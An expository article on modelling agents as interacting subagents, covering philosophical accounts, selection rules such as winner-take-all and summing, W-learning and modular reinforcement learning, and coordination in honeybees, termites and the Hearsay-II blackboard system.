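# Modelling an agent as interacting subagents with ranked or unranked goals

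## What is a subagent, and what does a subagent model claim?

A subagent model describes an agent, such as an animal, a person or a program, as a set of parts that each pursue a goal. It explains the agent's behaviour by how those parts interact. Philosophers, economists and biologists use such models to explain behaviour that seems to serve several goals at once.

A woman who has given up smoking walks past a shop that sells cigarettes. One can describe her as a single agent weighing two considerations, who walks on because her fear that one cigarette will lead to many outweighs the enjoyment she would get from it. One can also describe her as two competing subagents, one with the goal of smoking and one with the goal of staying off cigarettes, and say that she walks on because the second subagent wins. Both descriptions fit what she does, but under the second an observer would also expect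 the losing subagent to stay active. In *Agency in Plato's Republic*, the philosopher Christopher Bobonich describes something like this in ex-smokers, who can work out elaborate ways of getting cigarettes, and feel drawn to take the first step, while judging all along that it is best not to smoke. A defender of the first description can reply that a consideration may keep some of its pull after being outweighed, so the example does not settle which description is better.

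The idea goes back at least to Plato, who in *The Republic* describes a man who is thirsty yet unwilling to drink, and infers that one part of his soul urges him to drink while another forbids it. Plato divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite. In 1945 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, drew small networks of neurons in which one goal-directed circuit inhibits another, and used the word heterarchy for goals that form no single ranking. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1986), in *The Society of Mind*, proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. The idea grew largely out of his work with Seymour Papert on a robot that stacked children's blocks. Since 2018 the subject has been taken up again in agent foundations, a field that studies goal-directed systems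 mathematically. Some researchers ask when a group of subagents amounts to one rational agent, and others, Jan Kulveit among them, look for a theory that describes subagents and the agents they form with the same mathematics.

### Agents, goals and preferences

In these models, an agent is broadly anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by supposing that it chooses actions to further its goals, given its beliefs. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about. Minsky's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines a goal more mechanically, as the representation of an imagined final state inside a process whose actions tend to make the present situation more like that state. Minsky preferred this definition because it lets us speak of a goal without mentioning a person who has it. Different parts of one person can then have different goals without the person being aware of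 them.

Decision theorists usually work with preferences over outcomes instead of a list of goals. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers, and an expected-utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Suppose that the ex-smoker gives a utility of 5 to smoking a single cigarette and stopping there, −20 to a full relapse, and 0 to walking past. If p is the probability that buying a packet leads to relapse, then the expected utility of buying is

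5(1 − p) − 20p = 5 − 25p.

She buys if p is below one in five and walks past if it is above.

A utility function of this kind gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so an agent can only have one if its preferences are complete. If an agent's preferences are incomplete, there is some pair of options that it neither ranks nor is indifferent between. A small improvement to one option distinguishes indifference from incompleteness. Someone who is indifferent between training as a doctor and training as a musician will choose medicine if it pays slightly more. If they still can't choose after the pay rise, they were never indifferent, and their preferences are incomplete.

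A subagent is part of a larger agent and can itself be usefully described as pursuing a goal. The larger agent is the composite agent, which some authors call the superagent.

### Telling a subagent from a component

Every agent has parts, but most of them are not subagents, so a definition needs a test for when it is useful to describe a part as pursuing a goal. *True Believers*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), offers one based on several ways of predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we work out its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that it will do what it is designed to do. For example, most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. We take the intentional stance when we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it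 ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett holds that any system has beliefs in the fullest sense if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour from the intentional stance.

Applied loosely, the test excludes nothing. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett disqualifies it because everyone already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance added no predictive power. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay on large language models, similarly argues that one can ascribe beliefs to a hammer, but the design stance explains it better.

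The same standard applies to the parts of an agent. The ex-smoker's memory of the shop's opening hours is a component. She can use it to buy cigarettes or to avoid the shop, and it can be fully described as stored information. Her craving is a better candidate for a subagent. If the shop is shut, she may find herself drifting towards a colleague who smokes, and if the colleague is away, she may think of a reason to go to a party. An observer who assumes that part of her has the goal of getting a cigarette can predict detours she has never taken before.

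Feedback devices such as thermostats are harder to classify. Dennett would grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but he notes that the same mechanism, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states are barely about temperature. The case for ascribing beliefs and desires to it gets stronger as it gains more ways of detecting cold and responding to it. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a stricter condition, which is that talk of wants must unify behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. An animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, meets this condition, but an ordinary thermostat does not, because one mechanism accounts for everything it does. Bennett's condition is probably the better one for subagents, since a looser standard would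 count almost any feedback loop in the body.

One objection to this test is that it measures only the observer's ignorance, because someone with complete knowledge of the brain would not need subagents. Dennett answers a parallel objection about whole persons. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. They would miss a real pattern in the world if they did not see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would also have placed an order for 500 shares. Dennett holds that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. He also accepts that two rival interpretations of a person may predict about equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. So the ex-smoker could be correctly described both as one agent weighing considerations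 and as two competing subagents.

Readers of Plato disagree about how much a part must be able to do before it counts as an agent. Hendrik Lorenz argues that appetite, in Plato's account, cannot reason about means to ends, partly because Plato calls it unreasoning. Bobonich disagrees. Plato writes that appetite loves money because money satisfies its other desires, which suggests that appetite has some grasp of means. Others have proposed that appetite only learns to associate money with pleasure, but association requires repeated experience, and a person may feel tempted to cheat on taxes after only hearing about the benefits. The ex-smoker's plan for getting cigarettes must also belong to some part of her, and assigning it to reason would put reason in conflict with itself. Appetite passes a demanding test of agency if Bobonich is right, but is closer to a bundle of drives if Lorenz is.

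Minsky's vocabulary can mislead, because he uses "agent" for a process too simple to think. His main example is Builder, a process in a child's mind that makes towers out of blocks. Builder itself is a few switches that turn other processes on and off, and it contains no knowledge of building. Minsky calls it an "agency" when it is considered together with everything it sets in motion, because the whole appears to know how to build a tower. His agencies are the nearer equivalent of subagents. He had good reason to insist on simple parts, since a theory that explains an intelligent mind by intelligent parts still has to explain the intelligence of the parts. He compares such a theory to the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside.

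A mind can also have many specialised parts without having many subagents. For example, a single planner could hold all the goals and instruct many other parts that recognise faces, recall facts or move the limbs. That mind would be complicated, but it would be a single agent with tools.

### Descriptive and mechanistic claims

Someone who offers a subagent model may be making either of two claims, neither of which implies the other. The descriptive claim is that a system behaves as if subagents produced its behaviour. The mechanistic claim is that the system contains subagents, as distinct parts that each evaluate the options and influence the choice.

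A system can contain subagents without any sign of them in its choices. Suppose the ex-smoker's brain has two separate mechanisms. One assigns 5 to any outcome in which she smokes and 0 to walking past. The other assigns −25 to relapse and 0 to everything else. If her brain adds the two scores, buying a packet scores 5 − 25p, where p is the probability of relapse. This is the same expected utility that the single agent computed. She would therefore make the same choices as the single agent at every level of risk, and an observer who saw only her choices could not tell the two cases apart.

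The opposite mistake is to assume that a system contains the parts used to model it. A model can predict a system's behaviour well even if the system isn't divided that way. For example, a person with incomplete preferences may behave like a committee that changes course only when every member agrees, but the reason may be that they lack information about the options or stopped thinking before ranking them.

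The two claims therefore need different evidence. An agent's choices alone can support the descriptive claim, but supporting the mechanistic claim requires some access to the agent's internals. Ideally, an investigator could locate the supposed subagent, disable it, and see whether the agent stops pursuing that subagent's goal while pursuing its other goals as before.

Plato's argument from the thirsty man is an early attempt to infer real parts of the soul from mental conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Ethics and Politics in The Republic* explains that it rests on the principle that a single thing cannot act, or be acted on, in two opposite ways at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object. Conflicting attitudes therefore don't imply separate parts if they alternate quickly, which is how Hobbes explained mental conflict, or if they have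 different objects, as when someone wants both champagne and a martini. The argument establishes parts only when a person is drawn to and repelled by the same thing at the same moment, which outward behaviour alone can seldom show.

Scholars also disagree about what sort of parts the argument yields. Some take them to be merely conceptual, like the subsets of a set. The encyclopedia's entry favours the more literal reading, on which each part resembles an independent agent, but notes that something must then explain why the parts form one soul and not three. Anyone who makes the mechanistic claim about a person, an animal or a program must likewise explain why the parts form a single agent.

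### Four meanings of "hierarchy"

Much writing on subagents concerns whether their goals form a hierarchy, a word with several meanings. Michael Arbib observes in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* that "hierarchy" originally described social organisations in which an official has complete control over those at lower levels within his jurisdiction, and that applying it to ranked values is a metaphor. Writers also use it for goals that serve other goals, and for parts that make up larger wholes. Each meaning of "hierarchy" has a corresponding kind of heterarchy.

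| Meaning of "hierarchy" | A is above B when | The corresponding heterarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Priority among goals | A overrides B whenever they conflict | Circumstances decide which goal wins, or the winners of pairwise conflicts run in a circle |
| Goals and subgoals | The agent pursues B as a means to A | A and B are each a means to the other |
| Lines of command | A directs what B does | A directs B on one matter while B directs A on another |
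| Parts and wholes | A contains B | One part belongs to several wholes, none of which contains the others |

A system can be a hierarchy in only one of these senses. For example, an animal might have one circuit for fleeing and another for feeding, where activity in the first always suppresses the second. Fleeing then has priority over feeding, but the animal does not eat in order to flee, the fleeing circuit does not control how the animal eats, and neither circuit is part of the other. McCulloch's ranked values form this kind of hierarchy. He describes them as ends that an organism does not regard as means to anything else, ordered only by the ability of each to inhibit those below it.

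The separation also works in the other direction. Minsky imagines a process called Wrecker, whose goal is to knock towers down. When there is no tower to smash, Wrecker activates Builder, which makes building a subgoal of wrecking. The two come into conflict once the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not for Builder. The subgoal relation does not by itself determine which process prevails. Minsky considers the policy of leaving the decision to Wrecker, but this is an additional rule, and he thinks that in a real child the outcome would depend on many other processes.

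Heterarchy varies in the same way. The priorities of Minsky's child are heterarchical because play holds off eating and sleeping only until hunger or tiredness grows strong enough, or until the game goes badly. McCulloch's example is a circular preference, in which an animal prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He denied that this need be a defect. For lines of command, Minsky's example is two processes named See and Move. See may need Move to push a block aside to reveal what is behind it, while Move needs See to check that nothing is in the arm's way. Each works for the other, and neither is in charge. Move also belongs to two larger processes, one for fetching blocks and one for placing them, so the parts do not nest neatly either. Yet they all serve the goal of building a tower, so the same system is also a hierarchy of goals and subgoals.

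## How do several subagents produce one course of action?

An animal may have one circuit for fleeing and another for feeding, but it can't do both at once. A subagent model therefore needs a selection rule, a procedure that turns the subagents' evaluations into one action. The same subagents with the same goals can produce quite different behaviour under different rules.

Suppose a small animal has three subagents. Subagent 1 seeks food, Subagent 2 seeks warmth and Subagent 3 seeks safety. The animal can forage in the open (action a), stay in its burrow and eat stored food (action b), or forage at the mouth of the burrow (action c). Each subagent gives each action a value. The brackets show the subagent's loss, which is how far the action's value falls below that of the subagent's favourite action.

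| | a: open ground | b: burrow | c: burrow mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 (food) | 10 (0) | 4 (6) | 5 (5) |
| Subagent 2 (warmth) | 0 (8) | 8 (0) | 5 (3) |
| Subagent 3 (safety) | 0 (7) | 7 (0) | 5 (2) |
| Highest single value | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Sum of values | 10 | 19 | 15 |
| Worst loss | 8 | 6 | 5 |

### Three selection rules

Under winner-take-all, each subagent proposes its favourite action, and the animal performs the one with the highest value. Subagent 1 proposes a, which it values at 10. Subagents 2 and 3 both propose b, which they value at 8 and 7. The animal therefore performs a, foraging in the open, although Subagents 2 and 3 get nothing from it.

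Summing adds the three values for each action and picks the action with the largest total. The animal stays in its burrow because b totals 19, compared with 15 for c and 10 for a.

The third rule looks for the action whose worst loss is smallest. If vᵢ(x) is the value that subagent i gives to action x, the rule picks the x that minimises

maxᵢ [maxᵧ vᵢ(y) − vᵢ(x)].

Subagent 2 loses 8 if the animal forages in the open, and Subagent 1 loses 6 if it stays in the burrow. At the mouth of the burrow (c), neither loses more than 5, so the animal goes there. No subagent would have proposed c, so winner-take-all could not have chosen it. In *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, the computer scientist Mark Humphrys calls the rule of minimizing the largest loss "pure Minimize the Worst Unhappiness".

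Humphrys first considers a simpler version, taken from the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which selects the action that gives the worst-off subagent the highest value. This also selects c in the example. Humphrys rejects it because a subagent that gives every action a low value would take control of the animal. For instance, a fourth subagent might value a, b and c at −20, −21 and −21. Maximin would then select a and send the animal into the open, only to gain that subagent one point. Minimising the worst loss would still select c, since the fourth subagent never loses more than 1.

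Composite agents can also settle conflicts by an auction, a veto or a strict priority ranking.

### Comparing values between subagents

All three rules compare numbers from different subagents, but winner-take-all compares levels of value, so the subagents need a common zero as well as a common unit. If we add 3 to all of Subagent 2's values, it proposes b with a value of 11 and the animal stays in its burrow, although Subagent 2 still ranks the actions in the same order and by the same margins. This change does not affect the other two rules, because it raises every total equally and leaves every loss the same.

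Summing values and minimising the worst loss both still need a common unit, so that a point of food counts for as much as a point of warmth. If we triple Subagent 1's values, both rules switch to foraging in the open. The unit must come from outside the subagents' own preferences, because an expected-utility maximiser makes the same choices after someone triples its utility function or adds a constant to it.

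The rules also differ in whether the number of subagents matters. Suppose the animal has three identical copies of Subagent 1 instead of one. The totals become 30 for a, 27 for b and 25 for c, so summing now selects a. Minimising the worst loss still selects c, because a copy adds no new loss. Humphrys points out that under his rule one subagent with a loss of 0.5 outweighs three with losses of 0.3. Anyone who models an agent by summing must therefore decide how many subagents it has, which is awkward if two ways of dividing it predict its behaviour equally well.

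### W-learning

In the animal example, the subagents' values were given. Humphrys (1995) introduced W-learning, in which subagents learn both their values and how strongly to compete for the actions they prefer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Each subagent has its own rewards and learns a Q-value for every action in every situation. A Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow from an action, with later rewards counting for less.

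In each situation, every subagent proposes its best action with a weight, W, and the agent performs the proposal with the highest weight. Each losing subagent then compares the reward it had predicted from its own proposal with what it got, including the reward it now expects from the new situation, and moves its weight towards the difference. The more a subagent loses by being overruled, the higher its weight ends up. The winner does not update its weight. Its expected loss is zero, so updating would lower its weight until another subagent overtook it, and the contest would never end. With the winner's weight fixed, the contest for a situation ends when no other subagent can overtake the leader.

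The subagents do not need to understand each other's actions, since each observes only its own rewards. If they share the same set of actions, they can calculate their losses immediately from their Q-values, which Humphrys calls Negotiated W-learning. In the animal example, suppose Subagent 1 starts in the lead with a. Subagent 2 would lose 8, so it takes over with b. Subagent 1 now loses 6, which is too little to retake the lead, so the animal stays in its burrow. The contest ends with b whichever subagent starts. W-learning only approximates the pure rule, because it considers only actions that some subagent proposes and so cannot choose c, the compromise.

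In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) tested several methods on a simulated house robot that has to vacuum dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. An overall scoring function awarded 5 points for putting out fire on a square and 1 for picking up dirt, and deducted points for things like obstructing the family or leaving a fire burning.

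| Method | Best score per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner with a single overall reward | 6.285 |
| Hand-written program with a strict ranking of goals | 8.612 |
| W-learning, each weight using only what its subagent senses | 13.446 |
| Five learners, with a controller that learns which to obey | 13.641 |
| W-learning, each weight using the robot's full situation | 14.871 |
| Winner-take-all | 15.313 |
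| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

Winner-take-all did better than Humphrys expected. *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)* gives an example where it should choose badly. One subagent values two actions at 1.1 and 1, while another values them at 0 and 0.9. Winner-take-all picks the first action, for a combined reward of 1.1. W-learning picks the second, for a combined 1.9, because the second subagent would lose 0.9 by not getting its preferred action and the first would lose only 0.1. Making the second subagent stronger everywhere would not fix this in general, because in another situation it may be the one that should give way. Humphrys thinks such cases hardly arose in the house because most of the robot's goals amounted to moving towards or away from something. When two actions were nearly equal for one subagent, they were usually similar movements, and so nearly equal for the others as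 well.

The scores are weaker evidence about selection rules than their wide gaps make them seem. For winner-take-all and each form of W-learning, Humphrys used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, to find the reward sizes for eight subagents that scored best in this house. Larger differences between a subagent's rewards gave it more influence, so the search in effect chose the common unit to raise the overall score. One could instead rescale every subagent's values to the same average and spread, but Humphrys objects that this sets the inequalities between subagents at fixed levels without removing them.

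He had not tested summing either. He expected it to favour safe actions that satisfy most subagents, even when one subagent was about to lose its goal for good. He also expected it to make the robot dither, never pursuing any goal to its end. Winner-take-all has the opposite fault, because the subagent in charge ignores easy chances to serve the others.

### A simulation without learning

*Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of summing going wrong. Its simulated agent moves on a plane and cannot learn. At each step, the agent considers ten random movements of equal length and makes the one given the highest value by any single subagent. In the basic version, three subagents each seek a different green circle and a fourth has a mild aversion to a red circle. A green-seeking subagent becomes satisfied when the agent gets close enough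 to its circle, but the satisfaction gradually wears off.

The agent travels around the three green circles, sometimes in a regular circuit and sometimes doubling back, although nothing in the program plans a route. When the agent reaches a circle, the subagent for that circle is satisfied and the next strongest takes over. The first subagent becomes unsatisfied again while the agent is elsewhere.

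Small changes to the subagents disrupt this pattern. When the author strengthened the aversion to the red circle past a certain threshold, the agent stopped visiting the top green circle because the route passed too near the red one. The subagent that sought the top circle still existed, but its goal was never met. The author compares this to a person who gives up on something they want because of a trivial inconvenience.

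In another version, the author attached a mildly rewarding object to the agent itself, which the author compares to a smartphone. The object never gave lasting satisfaction, and the agent zigzagged and kept returning to circles it had just visited. The object's subagent was weak, but subagents output higher values for nearer goals, and this object was always near. A strong new goal disrupted the agent more simply, by drawing it away from all three circles it used to visit.

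The author then replaced winner-take-all with summing, and the agent went to one spot and stayed there. The pulls towards the circles probably balanced at a point between them, where any step towards one circle lost more from the others than it gained. If that point was too far from every circle to satisfy a subagent, the pulls stayed the same and the agent had no reason to leave. Winner-take-all avoids this trap because only one pull counts at a time. The author was still unsure which rule brains use, noting that two good reasons for an action seem to motivate us more than one, but two thousand reasons to go to the gym are not two thousand times as compelling.

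Another experiment shows a risk in judging a composite agent by its subagents' frustration. The author added up the values of all the goals that the agent was ignoring at each moment, called the total "suffering", and searched for a new goal that would minimise this total over the agent's life. The most stable solution was an overwhelming aversion that made the agent flee from everything it sought. The agent felt little pull towards its goals when it was far from them, so ignoring them added little to the total.

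The simulation shows that circuits, avoidance and distraction can arise from a few simple goals and one selection rule, without a planner. This counters the claim that such behaviour requires something more sophisticated. A reader of *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* commented that the simulation does not show that people become distracted in the same way, and the author accepts this. The author chose the goals and their strengths, and the results are pictures of paths, with no human data for comparison. A single function of the agent's position and current levels of satisfaction could also produce the same movements without subagents.

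### Learning when others may be in control

A subagent that learns faces a difficulty that the 2019 agent did not. The value of an action depends on what happens next, and other subagents have a say in that. In standard Q-learning, a learner updates its estimate for an action towards

r + γ maxᵧ Q(s′, y),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum expresses an assumption that the learner will choose the next action itself. A single agent can safely assume this, but a subagent cannot.

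Suppose that the animal in the three-action example sums its subagents' values, without discounting, and can either accept an option worth 7 to each subagent or go on to choose between a, b and c. Each subagent expects to get its favourite action if the animal goes on, so the three report 10, 8 and 7. The total of 25 is more than the 21 from accepting, so the animal goes on. It then picks b and gets 19, which is less than the 21 it turned down. Each subagent's forecast would have been sensible if that subagent alone controlled the animal, but the forecasts could not all come true, because they required the animal to be in the open and in its burrow at once.

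Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents of this kind. Each subagent has its own reward function and its own learning process, and it reports a Q-value for every possible action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. They showed that if the subagents use ordinary Q-learning, the behaviour of the whole is suboptimal. Their correction is for each subagent to use another standard algorithm, Sarsa, which replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the composite agent actually takes next:

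r + γ Q(s′, y′).

Here y′ is that next action. In the example, the subagents learn that going on leads to b, and they report 4, 8 and 7. The total is now 19, so the animal accepts the 21. Russell and Zimdars showed that with Sarsa the composite agent learns a globally optimal policy, meaning a way of acting that earns the most total reward. This works because all the subagents forecast the same future, so their forecasts add up to a correct forecast for the whole agent.

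The correction also matters for W-learning, because Humphrys's subagents use ordinary Q-learning. Each subagent calculates its loss from being overruled as if it will regain control at the next step. If other subagents keep overruling it, its weight may understate that loss.

### One learner for each need

Separate learners can do better than a single learner, even though summing can leave an agent stuck and separate learners can misjudge the future. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) found this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a simulated animal that has to keep several internal levels, such as water and glucose, near their set-points.

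The agent moved around a small grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It could see the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels. Each level started at 0.5, had a set-point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step, so the agent could not stay at one resource without letting its other levels fall. It learned over a single run of 30,000 steps. One design used a single neural network with one reward for all four needs. The other used four networks, each with a reward for one need, and chose actions by summing their Q-values. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and used the discount factor that had worked best for the single network.

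The designs differed most in how much they needed to explore. A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so programmers usually make it act at random for a while. The single learner did better with a longer random period, up to 10,000 steps. The four-learner agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random actions. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the subagents explored for one another, because while the agent sought water for one, the others learned about places they would not have chosen to visit.

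The researchers also fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through the run, far above anything the networks had encountered. The four-learner agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single learner's levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover. Part of this difference may come from the reward formulas rather than the number of networks. The single learner's reward depended on reductions in the square root of the summed fourth powers of all four deviations. With one deviation stuck at 15, raising another level by 1 to its set-point earns the single learner about 0.002, compared with 1 if all the other levels were at their set-points. In the four-learner design, the subagent for that level still receives the full 1.

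The result seems to conflict with both of the earlier warnings. The four-learner agent summed its values without getting stuck, probably because its needs kept growing. Raising a level by 0.1 earns a subagent 0.79 when the level is 4 below its set-point, but only 0.19 when it is 1 below. If the agent lingers between two resources, satisfying the neglected need becomes steadily more valuable until it outweighs the other. The subagents were also ordinary Q-learners, and Russell and Zimdars had shown that summing the values of such learners is suboptimal. The discount factor of 0.5 may have reduced this problem, because a reward five steps away counted for only about 3 per cent of its value and mistakes about the distant future hardly mattered. Subagents that give more weight to later rewards could do worse.

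Dulberg and colleagues extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023). In various simulated environments, agents with one subagent per need again explored without outside prompting and coped better with change. They also still kept their levels near the set-points as the number of needs increased. The researchers attribute the last two advantages to this built-in exploration and to representing more efficiently what each subagent has to learn. They suggest that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

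That suggestion goes well beyond the simulations, which can show that a divided design has advantages but not that evolution selected for them. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the 2023 study more modestly, as an extension of an existing framework to independent subagents that compete when the agent selects an action. The comparison in the 2022 paper also depends on its baseline, a standard single learner that explored by acting at random. Programmers can make a single learner explore in other ways, such as rewarding it for visiting unfamiliar situations. A stricter test would give the single learner one of these methods and a reward formula that still works when one need cannot be met.

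## How do subagents signal to one another?

A selection rule can combine the subagents' evaluations only if they reach whatever makes the choice. A direct signal is a message, such as a bid, a vote or an inhibition, that one subagent sends to others or to a central arbitrator. An indirect signal is a change in a shared environment or shared state to which other subagents respond. For example, the part of the ex-smoker that wants to stay off cigarettes might throw away her lighter, which changes the situation her craving will respond to tomorrow without sending it a message.

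| | Direct signal | Indirect signal |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The subagents or arbitrator that the sender addresses | Any subagent that later comes across the change |
| How long it lasts | Usually only as long as the exchange, so the sender may have to repeat it | Until it decays or something else alters it |
| What it costs | Time and effort for each message | Often little, if the change is a by-product of acting |
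| How it can mislead | The sender can exaggerate or pass on an error | The change can outlast its cause, or have a different cause from the usual one |

### Honeybees choosing a nest

In spring, several thousand worker bees may leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby while several hundred scouts look for a new nest site. Because the swarm has to end up in one place, we can treat it as a composite agent, with the scouts that favour each site forming a subagent whose goal is to move there.

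A honeybee scout that has found a good site performs a waggle dance. She runs forward while waggling her body, then circles back and repeats the run. The direction and duration of the run indicate the direction and distance of the site. Bees that follow the dance may visit the site and then dance for it themselves. A bee can counter this recruitment with a stop signal, in which she butts her head against a dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. A dancer usually continues after one stop signal but becomes more likely to stop as she receives more.

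In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Seeley, Visscher and colleagues investigated who sends these signals to whom. They took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nesting cavities and offered each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts with pink paint at one box and yellow at the other, then used video and a microphone to identify who sent each stop signal. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts marked at the other box and 24 from scouts marked at their own.

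Once a swarm had chosen, this bias disappeared, and dancers received 185 signals from the other box's scouts and 210 from their own. The signals now seemed to stop all recruitment, which would help bring the scouts back before the swarm flew. In two more swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals during the decision, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes. One would expect this difference if scouts mainly inhibit their rivals.

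A mathematical model suggests why it matters which dancers the scouts inhibit. Suppose 60 scouts favour site A and 40 favour site B, which is equally good. If scouts stop only dancers for the other site, any of 60 bees might stop a dancer for B, but only 40 might stop a dancer for A. B loses a larger share of its dancers, recruits fewer new scouts and falls further behind. If scouts stopped any dancer they met, both groups would lose the same share and the signals would not widen the gap.

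In the model, the swarm stays deadlocked between equal sites if scouts send few stop signals. Above a critical rate of signalling to opponents, it settles on one of them at random. If one site is sufficiently better, the swarm converges on it. The experiment supports the model's assumption that scouts inhibit their rivals, but Seeley and colleagues did not show that a real swarm without stop signals would remain deadlocked. The best form of inhibition may also depend on the task. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* (2019) models colonies choosing between feeders whose quality changes, and finds that the form of inhibition can strongly affect how a colony adapts.

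A stop signal can inform a bee about something she has not encountered. *Honey Bee Inhibitory Signaling Is Tuned to Threat Severity* reports that, in Asian honeybees, stop signals prompted by different predators reduced dancing to different degrees, although none of the dancers trained to visit a feeder had met the predator. The sender may lack first-hand knowledge too. *Hive Minded* reports that the stop signals that followed a change in food quality probably came from bees that had not experienced the change. A colony can therefore respond quickly to news from a few members, but a mistaken signal could spread among bees that cannot check it.

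### Trails and building sites

In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word stigmergy for coordination through traces that animals leave in their surroundings. He was trying to explain how termites build an orderly nest while each seems to work alone. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes how termites build pillars. Workers first drop soil pellets in random places. The pellets contain pheromone, a chemical that attracts other termites. Once a heap reaches a critical size, it attracts more workers, whose pellets make it more attractive still. If there are too few workers, the pheromone disappears between visits and no pillar forms.

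Ant trails can grow by the same feedback. In a simple example, a double bridge gives ants two routes between their nest and some food. Suppose one branch takes a minute to cross and the other takes two, each ant leaves one unit of pheromone per crossing, and two ants set out together on different branches. After two minutes, the ant on the short branch has reached the food and returned, leaving two units, while the ant on the long branch has only just reached the food, leaving one. If the next ant chooses in proportion to the pheromone, it has a two in three chance of taking the short branch and adding to the stronger trail, even though no ant has compared the routes.

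Feedback can also break a tie between equal branches, depending on how sharply ants respond to differences in pheromone. Suppose that six of the first ten ants happen to go left. If the next ant chooses in proportion to the pheromone, it goes left with a probability of 0.6, which on average only preserves the lead. If it responds to the square of the amount on each branch, the probability is

6² / (6² + 4²) = 36/52 ≈ 0.69.

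The lead tends to grow until almost every ant uses the left branch. Because a small accident at the start decides the outcome, the same feedback could lead a colony to settle on the worse of two routes.

Pheromone trails evaporate unless ants renew them. Theraulaz and Bonabeau note that in some ant species, a colony that has found several food sources settles on the nearest. Ants renew the pheromone on a short route before it evaporates, but on a long route it may evaporate before the next ant arrives. A trail to exhausted food also fades once ants stop renewing it, which limits how long it can mislead them.

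An indirect signal can vary in more than strength. Paper wasps (*Polistes*), for example, respond to the shape of the unfinished nest. In the colonies studied, a wasp added a cell with a probability of 0.55 at a site that already had three adjacent walls, but only 0.057 at a site with two. Simulated wasps with these probabilities filled in one row before starting another and built round combs like those in nature. When the simulated wasps always built at both kinds of site, the combs were lobed and indented.

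A solitary wasp of the genus *Paralastor* shows how such a signal can mislead. It builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, and the result of each stage prompts the next. In a 1978 experiment, Smith made a hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The hole resembled the nest entrance where the wasp normally starts building, so the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first.

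### A shared blackboard

Programmers can give the parts of a system a shared state to read and change. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a program built this way at Carnegie-Mellon University. The program answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and correctly interpreted 90 per cent of test sentences.

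The speech-understanding system Hearsay-II was made up of independent programs, called knowledge sources, that communicated through a shared database called the blackboard. Each knowledge source responded to a particular kind of entry by adding or changing other entries. In this way the programs divided the work of resolving ambiguities in speech, which can occur in several places at once. For example, a listener who cannot distinguish "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", has four possible readings of "tell Bob rings".

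For example, one knowledge source divided the sound into short segments. These segments triggered a second source that proposed types of syllable, and the syllable types triggered a third that proposed words, typically about 50 for each syllable position. Other sources joined words into phrases or predicted which words might come next. Whenever an entry appeared or changed, another program rated its credibility. A word became more credible if it fitted both the sound and the words around it. Rival entries could stay on the blackboard together, so an early mistake did not have to determine the final interpretation.

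Entries on the blackboard soon triggered more possible actions than the computer had time to perform. A scheduler therefore estimated the usefulness of each waiting action and ran the one with the highest priority. It also recalculated its confidence in the best entries if they did not soon become part of a larger interpretation. Like the evaporation of an ant trail, this kept old information from directing the search indefinitely.

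Hearsay-II relied on indirect signals but still had a central scheduler, which an ant colony lacks. Its knowledge sources are also doubtful examples of subagents. The one that proposes words looks up syllables in a dictionary. Because that mechanism explains what it does, there is little reason, by Bennett's condition, to say that it wants anything.

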